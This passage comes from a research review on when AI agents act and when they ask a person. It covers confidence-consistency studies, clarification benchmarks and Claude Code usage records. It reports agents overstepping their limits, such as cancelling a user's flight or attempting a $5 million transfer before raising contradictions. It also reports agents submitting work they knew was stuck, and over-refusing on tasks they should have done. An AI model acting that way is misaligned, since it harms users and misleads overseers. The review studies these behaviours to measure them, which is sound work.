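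In the second test, the models could answer a trivia question or use a search tool. They were told that the tool was reliable and that they should search only if unsure. Because each model might have its own confidence threshold for searching, Pal and colleagues checked only whether models searched more often when less confident. Most did, but the relationship was moderate. It was close to zero for Mistral Small's stated confidence and for a measure of Llama 3.1 8B's confidence based on its token probabilities.

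In the third test, the model was told its answer was incorrect. A consistent model should more readily give up answers it was less confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest to this, while the two Gemini 2.5 models did no better than much smaller open models. Across all the tests, how well calibrated a model was correlated only weakly with how consistently it acted (0.17 on average).

Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides the action, or that the model may have no fixed belief to measure. They think both explanations are partly right. Smolin and Wilder's results make the lack of a fixed belief a less likely explanation for the most capable recent models. The two studies also used different standards. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate curve to each prompt, which allows for consistent distortions, whereas Pal and colleagues'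 betting test required the stated number and the bet to match directly.

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) collected the model's belief and action in the same reply. Models played a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where its opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was royal. Four other configurations were right between 14% and 50% of the time, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures.

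The royal piece may have been almost impossible to locate, since none of the predictors Joshi tested reliably did better than giving every piece the same probability. In that case, a calibrated model would have stated low probabilities, so the difficulty of the task doesn't justify the high ones.

Joshi separates the question of whether a model's beliefs are calibrated from whether its actions agree with them. When Gemini had named at least two squares where the royal piece might be, 73.6% of its captures were on squares it had not named. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because capturing a piece is often useful in chess whether or not it is royal. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal. To infer costs from such moves, an observer would have to know everything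 else the model gained from them.

To infer an agent's costs, an observer needs to know the belief the agent acted on, whether or not that belief was accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) presents evidence that reported confidence is closer to this belief than to an accurate probability. This may not entirely help the observer, because if reported confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to answer, it already includes some of the costs the observer is trying to infer.

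### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, distinguish *stability*, which means behaving the same way when irrelevant details change, from *consistency* across larger changes, such as higher stakes. A test of equivalent wordings measures stability in this sense. For choices between acting and escalating, the studies above suggest the following design:

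| Feature of the prompt | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and payoffs | Fixed | Changing them changes the best choice |
| Who bears the costs | Fixed | A model may reasonably take fewer risks for someone else |
| Evidence about the case | Fixed | It can change the belief |
| Options and sample answers | Fixed | They can make one choice more likely |
| Amount of reasoning | Fixed within each comparison | It can change both the belief and the arithmetic |
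| Form of the costs: threshold, error costs or bet | Varied | The best choice is the same |
| Chance of success or chance of failure | Varied | Each implies the other |
| Order, layout and phrasing | Varied | They carry no information about the decision |

The experimenter should also repeat each wording several times, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Asking for the agent's belief under every wording, after the same reasoning as the decision, helps show whether a shift in the decision comes from the belief or the costs. The test needs several cost ratios, because an agent that always escalates would pass any test that required only identical behaviour.

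Mikaelson and colleagues applied many of these variations to a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They changed the order, layout and reply format, rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its content, and in 31 others added a sentence that should not matter. The sure amount at which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched moved by less than 0.2 tokens, leaving aside the most variable fifth of the rewrites. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by between 0.4 and 1.5 tokens, depending on what changed. (The accompanying text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but the figures measure variation, so it was the least.)

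The researchers suspect that the most stable models simply calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the prompt words the gamble. A model that is stable across wordings may still treat risk differently when the stakes or the owner of the payoff change. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 would give up a gamble for 9.1 tokens when the tokens were its own and for 8.0 when they belonged to a person. These differences are not instability, because the decisions themselves differ, but they matter for an agent that spends a user's time and risks a user's files.

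Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded realistic scenarios in which models had avoided risk. In three scenarios where the prompt stated the consequence of a bad result, such as the closure of a bridge, the switching point moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In three where the prompt gave only a quantity, so the model had to judge how much a low result mattered, it moved by 0.15 to 0.24. These are only six scenarios, but an agent with no stated costs must similarly judge how much a bad result matters. Its implicit threshold may therefore change with the wording even if it follows stated costs reliably, so an experimenter should test implicit thresholds and responses to stated costs separately.

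## Agents that can question a person: benchmarks and usage records

Most of the tests described so far gave a model one decision at a time and nobody to consult. An agent at work can look for information, ask a person a question and continue with the answer. To study when agents ask, researchers remove information from a task that an agent could otherwise do, provide a simulated user who has that information, and record whether the agent asks and whether it finishes the task.

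### Removing information and supplying a user

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests tool use across many online services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work in a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. A language model identified the details each task depended on, such as a file name, a threshold or a time range, and removed one or two of them.

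Removing a detail from a task does not always matter. In one task, the agent had to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save a spreadsheet with columns for names and total earnings. The altered version omits the calculation, but the agent can still infer it from the column heading.

Pu and colleagues therefore classified each variant by the results of an agent's three attempts at it without help. A variant was *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if at least one succeeded but the attempts ended differently, and *benign* if all three reached the same successful result. They discarded variants that had turned into a different but complete task, such as a request for all users instead of users aged 18 to 34. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants.

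Three attempts are too few to rule out a lucky guess. An agent that guesses the missing detail correctly 20% of the time fails three times in a row 51% of the time, so some variants labeled outcome-critical can probably be solved by guessing. The label also depends on the agent. Without asking anything, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical coding variants in at least one of three runs, while GPT-5.2 solved none.

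The simulated user is another language model, which has the original instructions and reveals only the removed details. It replies immediately, no matter how many questions it gets. An agent optimizing only for its score would therefore lose almost nothing by asking about everything, so any restraint must come from its training or its prompt.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), domain experts put three to five obstacles into each of 300 coding and database tasks. An obstacle might be a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements. For instance, a database question might ask about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be. The researchers kept a task only if agents almost never passed it without help and at least one model usually passed it when told how to resolve every obstacle. An agent that asks about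 an obstacle gets a prepared answer, and any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question".

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair but stop in the second, which differs by a single change to the instructions, the data or the tools. Refusing and asking a question both count as stopping, so the results don't separate the two. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

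### How often agents ask

Pu and colleagues warned agents in the prompt that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. The share of trials in which an agent asked at least one question still ranged from 0% to 97%.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
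| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Only GPT-5.2 asked often in all three settings. Sonnet's rate fell from 73% on MCP-Atlas to 11% on the coding tasks. The coding tasks include fewer outcome-critical variants, but this explains only part of the fall. If Sonnet had asked at the same rate as on MCP-Atlas within each class of variant, its rate on the coding tasks would have been at least 57%.

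Asking less did not always lower the success rate. On the coding tasks, Sonnet solved 79% of variants in at least one of three runs, whether or not it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 solved 69% when it could not ask and 91% when it could. An estimate that treated each unasked question as evidence of the cost Sonnet places on interrupting people would not account for how often Sonnet managed without the answer.

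*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that in 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues' trials on the same benchmark found the same order but much higher rates, at 87%, 79% and 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so the prompts alone may not explain the gap.

How often an agent asks also depends on its *harness*, the software that assembles the information the model sees, runs its tool calls and returns the results. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with one complete and six incomplete versions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for information or permission in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to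 10.7% of runs with the other three.

Average request rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points. Nearly all the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, as the other three differed by only about two points. So one unusual harness can matter more than the choice of model, but the study gives little reason to think that harnesses generally do. A cost ratio inferred from an agent's questions in one harness may still not hold in another.

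### What the forgone questions were worth

Pu and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the user. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, three times each, under the original prompt and three altered versions. One version described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, another a user who was doing other work but available, and the third a busy executive whom the agent should not disturb.

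These descriptions work like an experiment that changes the price of a good and measures how much people buy. The table shows the average *checkpoint score*, the percentage of a task's requirements that the agent met. When the agent had no user to ask, the average was 39.3%.

| User | Questions in 300 trials | Checkpoint score | Gain per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0 | 40 points |
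| Original prompt | 186 | 62.6 | 38 points |
| Working but available | 241 | 63.1 | 30 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9 | 29 points |

The last column compares each score with 39.3. One point is 1% of the requirements of a single task. With the executive, for example, the average score was 16.7 points higher, which adds up to 5,010 points over 300 trials, or about 40 for each of the 124 questions.

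The same arithmetic gives the value of the questions that the agent asked the supervisor but not the executive. The agent asked the executive 266 − 124 = 142 fewer questions, and its average score was 64.9 − 56.0 = 8.9 points lower, for a total loss of 8.9 × 300 = 2,670 points. Each of these questions was therefore worth 2,670/142, or about 19 points, on average. That is less than half the value of the questions the agent still asked the executive, as one would expect if it dropped the less useful questions first.

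The agent also asked more often when the missing information mattered more. It averaged 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign variants with the executive.

Suppose that Sonnet knew what each question was worth and asked whenever that value exceeded a threshold, the number of points it counted against interrupting the person. Moving from the supervisor to the executive would then eliminate exactly the questions whose values lay between the two thresholds. Their average value of 19 points would also lie between them, so it would be a minimum for the executive's threshold and a maximum for the supervisor's, but not an estimate of either. For example, thresholds of 5 points for the supervisor and 35 for the executive could produce the same average.

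Even that reading assumes that the description changes only the cost of asking. But the executive prompt instructed the agent to interrupt only if it would otherwise make a factual error, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The supervisor prompt instructed it not to guess. An agent could follow either prompt without weighing the user's time against the checkpoint score.

The calculation also uses the questions' actual benefit, but inferring the cost an agent places on asking requires the benefit it expected. If Sonnet expected a reply to add 5 points when it would have added 19, skipping the question shows only that Sonnet placed the cost of asking above 5 points. The agent also may not value the checkpoint score the way the calculation assumes. MCP-Atlas counts a task as passed when the agent meets at least 75% of its requirements, so rising from 20% to 39% would not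 help an agent that wanted only to pass.

Finally, the estimate holds only if the missing questions account for the whole fall in the score and are comparable with one another. The prompts may also have changed how carefully the agent worked. An agent trying not to disturb someone might pack several questions into one message, which a language model grading the questions found to be the most common fault in all five models. Chance may also have affected the measured difference in scores. If the true difference were 5 points instead of 8.9, each missing question would be worth about 11 points.

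A more direct experiment would deduct a stated number of points for each question, vary that number, and give the agent no advice about when to ask. If the agent also said beforehand how much it expected to gain from a reply, the deduction at which it stopped asking would give a much better estimate of the cost it places on asking.

### Scores that contain a price of their own

Combining asking and finishing in one score requires choosing how heavily to penalize needless questions. Trinh and colleagues use *Ask-F1*, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of questions that were on target) and *recall* (the share of obstacles the agent resolved). The score is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five obstacles by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

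If each on-target question resolves a new obstacle, the score is

Ask-F1 = 2T / (n + k),

where T is the number of obstacles resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of obstacles. One more question raises the expected score when its chance of being on target is greater than T/(n + k), which is half the current score. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 58% should therefore ask a question that has at least a 29% chance of being on target, while an agent with a score of 22% should ask at 11%. The price of a question in this metric depends on how well the agent is already doing. It has nothing to do with the user's time or the harm a mistake would cause, so a high score does not mean that an agent weighs those costs well.

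The results on the database tasks were:

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when able to ask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the coding tasks when it had to ask for some of the information, compared with 67% to 85% when it had all of it. Pass rates fall partly because an agent has to resolve every obstacle in a task. If it has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four obstacles, it resolves all four 13% of the time.

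Trinh and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each on-target question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of obstacles it had found. With four obstacles, finding another one was worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question was worth asking if it had at least a 15% chance of success. Precision, recall and pass rates all improved on tasks kept out of training. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa. The test used just 30 tasks of each kind, but like the fine-tuning for escalation described earlier, it shows that developers can change this behaviour by rewarding it.

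In Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Gemini was right on about 90% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65% of those where it should have stopped, while Opus was right on 77% and 79%. Opus was the only model that was right more often when it should have stopped than when it should have acted. On average, models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted and 59% when they should have stopped.

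In half the pairs, the agent was asked to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and in the other half it was asked only for a report or an analysis. An agent that took the cost of mistakes into account would presumably decline or ask more often in the first group. But the agents did so in 63% of responses to tasks that changed something and in 62% of the others. This is some evidence that they did not adjust to the stakes, although a wrong report can also do serious harm, and the researchers did not assign a cost to mistakes in either group.

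Agents also have to stop in time. In one case, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. An observer who read only the final message would think some of these agents were cautious, because they ended by declining or raising the problem.

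### Which answers help, and when

Huang and colleagues estimated how much agents would gain from the information they requested. Nobody answered the requests, so the researchers replaced the result of each run containing a request with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the instructions were complete. They scored task completion and compliance with the task's rules separately, and a run succeeded only if it achieved both. The table gives averages for the task versions with missing information.

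| What was missing | Completed | Complied with the rules | Succeeded | Estimated gain in success from replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints, such as files not to open | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Agents that lacked the constraints finished as many tasks as agents with complete instructions, but almost always broke a rule that nobody had told them about. They rarely asked, so replies could not have helped them much. The instructions gave them little reason to suspect that a rule existed, so we can't conclude that they placed a low cost on breaking rules. The estimated gains assume that a single request would bring back all the missing information, as if the user had supplied it at the start, so they are probably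 closer to an upper limit than to what a real conversation would achieve.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by preventing agents from asking and inserting the missing information at a set point, in a message worded like an afterthought from the user. The experiment used 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants and took each agent's usual number of actions on the complete task as its full length. These are the shares of MCP-Atlas variants that agents solved in at least one of three runs:

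| Missing information | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, such as a data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

Learning the goal after 10% of the task was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% made no difference. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% usually meant after the first action. The figures for inputs decline more gradually, but they come from only 28 combinations of model and variant, and the goal figures come from 18. The abstract's claim that any information arriving after the middle does more harm than none is stronger than these data support. Late information about the constraints still helped on the coding tasks, where 68% were solved when it arrived 90% of the way through and 56% when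 it never arrived.

An agent that assigns a fixed penalty to interrupting people should therefore ask about the goal at the start of a short task and stay silent near the end. An observer who ignored timing could mistake the late silence for a high penalty. In the 300 sessions, when agents did ask, their first question came on average 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper concludes that this is too late for questions about the goal. However, those sessions came from TheAgentCompany, where even complete instructions raised success on goal variants only from 12% to 20%, and the timing of the information made no clear difference. The delay may therefore have made little difference to these agents' success.

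An agent cannot always ask at the start either. Trinh and colleagues designed most of their obstacles to appear only after the agent had begun work. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the database, the share of obstacles it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

### Three reasons for not asking

Suppose an agent told to clean a folder deletes a draft without asking. It may have failed to notice that the request was unclear. It may have noticed but felt sure that the user wanted the draft gone. Or it may have been unsure and still thought a question would cost the user too much. Only the last explanation concerns the price of asking, and the three predict different responses to changes in the task:

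| Reason for not asking | What should make the agent ask | What should have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the gap | Pointing out the gap | Making questions cheaper |
| It expected to guess right | Evidence that its guess may be wrong | Pointing out a gap it already knows about |
| It treated questions as costly | Making questions cheaper | Pointing out a gap it already knows about |

An agent may not ask about a gap because it didn't notice it or because it judged asking too costly, and confusing these two reasons can produce a large error. If an agent notices only 30% of the gaps but asks about every one it notices, it places no cost on asking. Someone who assumed that it noticed all the gaps would conclude that it judged asking too costly for the other 70%.

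Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that much of the GPT models' failure to ask comes from not noticing that information is missing. An agent that asked little because it placed a high cost on asking would ask only the questions most likely to be on target, so a high share of its questions should be on target. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the obstacles and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%, but about 55% of each model's questions were on target. This evidence is indirect, because the two models may also differ in how well they word questions. In a language model's classification of more than 3,600 failed runs, the GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without showing any sign of doubt, which also suggests that they didn't notice the missing information.

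Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently. In 45% of the failures that the classifier put under "alignment", Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. It had noticed the problem, so the remaining explanations are the other two reasons or a failure to consider asking. In Liu and colleagues' tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The agent may still not have recognised the problem in those cases, and finding out would require its reasoning or a follow-up question about what it had noticed.

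Pu and colleagues deleted details from a set of office tasks, and 146 of the resulting variants were outcome-critical. The number rose to 173 when they replaced the same details with vague phrases such as "the file". They suggest that agents make confident assumptions when they read a vague phrase, but more easily recognise a deletion as missing information. If so, a change in wording can reduce the number of questions agents ask without any change in the cost of an interruption.

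The experiment with different users comes closest to isolating Sonnet's reluctance to ask, because the description of the user changed while the missing information stayed the same. It shows that Sonnet could think of at least some of the 142 questions it did not ask the executive. But an instruction not to guess may also have made Sonnet look harder for missing information when the supervisor was waiting, and the researchers did not ask Sonnet how sure it was of its guesses.

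None of these benchmarks measures that confidence, so none can fully separate the second reason from the third. Inserting the answer automatically, as in the timing experiment, shows how much the answer is worth but not why an agent did not ask for it. A researcher could pause an agent when it reaches a gap and make several copies of the session. One copy would report whether anything was unclear, another would give the probability that its interpretation was right, and the rest would continue the task, each told a different charge for asking a question.

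### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 interactive sessions between real users and Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It counts by *turn*, the period from a user's message until Claude stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more often as tasks became more complex, but their rate rose more slowly.

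According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and the user interrupted in 7.1%. These rates are per turn, so they are not comparable with the benchmarks' rates, which count whole trials. If each turn had an independent 16.4% chance of containing a question, about half of four-turn sessions would contain at least one.

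More experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people who had used it for around 10 sessions. They also let it act without step-by-step approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by the time they had completed 750, compared with roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

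Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
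| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of Claude's stops tell us little about how it weighs making a mistake against interrupting the user. An agent cannot guess a password it lacks, and asking may be the only way to get a test result from the user's machine. A user interrupting Claude does not always mean that Claude should have asked a question, since many users stepped in because the agent was slow or because they no longer needed it.

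### Why these records do not yield a cost ratio

Agents ask more questions on complex tasks, as expected if they ask when unsure, but this rise is compatible with very different costs. In the folder example, a mistake takes 20 minutes and a question takes 2, so an agent expecting a clear reply asks when it is less than 90% sure. If complex tasks more often leave it below 90%, it will ask more often even if the costs stay the same. It would also ask more often if it were just as sure on complex tasks but expected a mistake to take 60 minutes, which would raise its threshold to about 97%. Either change could double the rate of questions, and the records contain neither the agent's confidence nor the cost of a mistake.

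Users also choose which tasks to give the agent. Someone who finds it unreliable on database changes may stop asking for them, which removes from the records the cases where its mistakes would do the most harm. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. It also reports that Claude took about 5 actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. A difference in question rates between two months, or between two groups of users, may therefore come from the tasks and the instructions even if the agent is the same.

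Users' settings also affect how much harm a wrong guess can do. By default, Claude Code needs approval for each action, so the user can catch a mistake before it happens. Users who switch to automatic approval lose that chance. Comparing the agent's questions under the two settings does not isolate its response to this change, because experienced users choose automatic approval more often and also write different instructions.

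To estimate the error cost, an observer would need to know how often Claude guessed right when it did not ask. Anthropic did not observe what happened after the sessions. It had a model judge success from the transcript, looking for evidence such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. By the strictest measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Those figures cover whole sessions, not individual guesses, and work based on a wrong assumption can pass the tests and cause trouble weeks later.

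The records do not show what Claude would have done if it had not asked. If 90% of its guesses would have been right, most of the questions may have been unnecessary, but if only 40% would have been right, asking prevented a lot of damage. A developer could find out by having the agent record its best guess before each question and comparing that guess with the user's answer. To estimate the risk of not asking, the developer would also need to check a random sample of the turns in which the agent did not ask.
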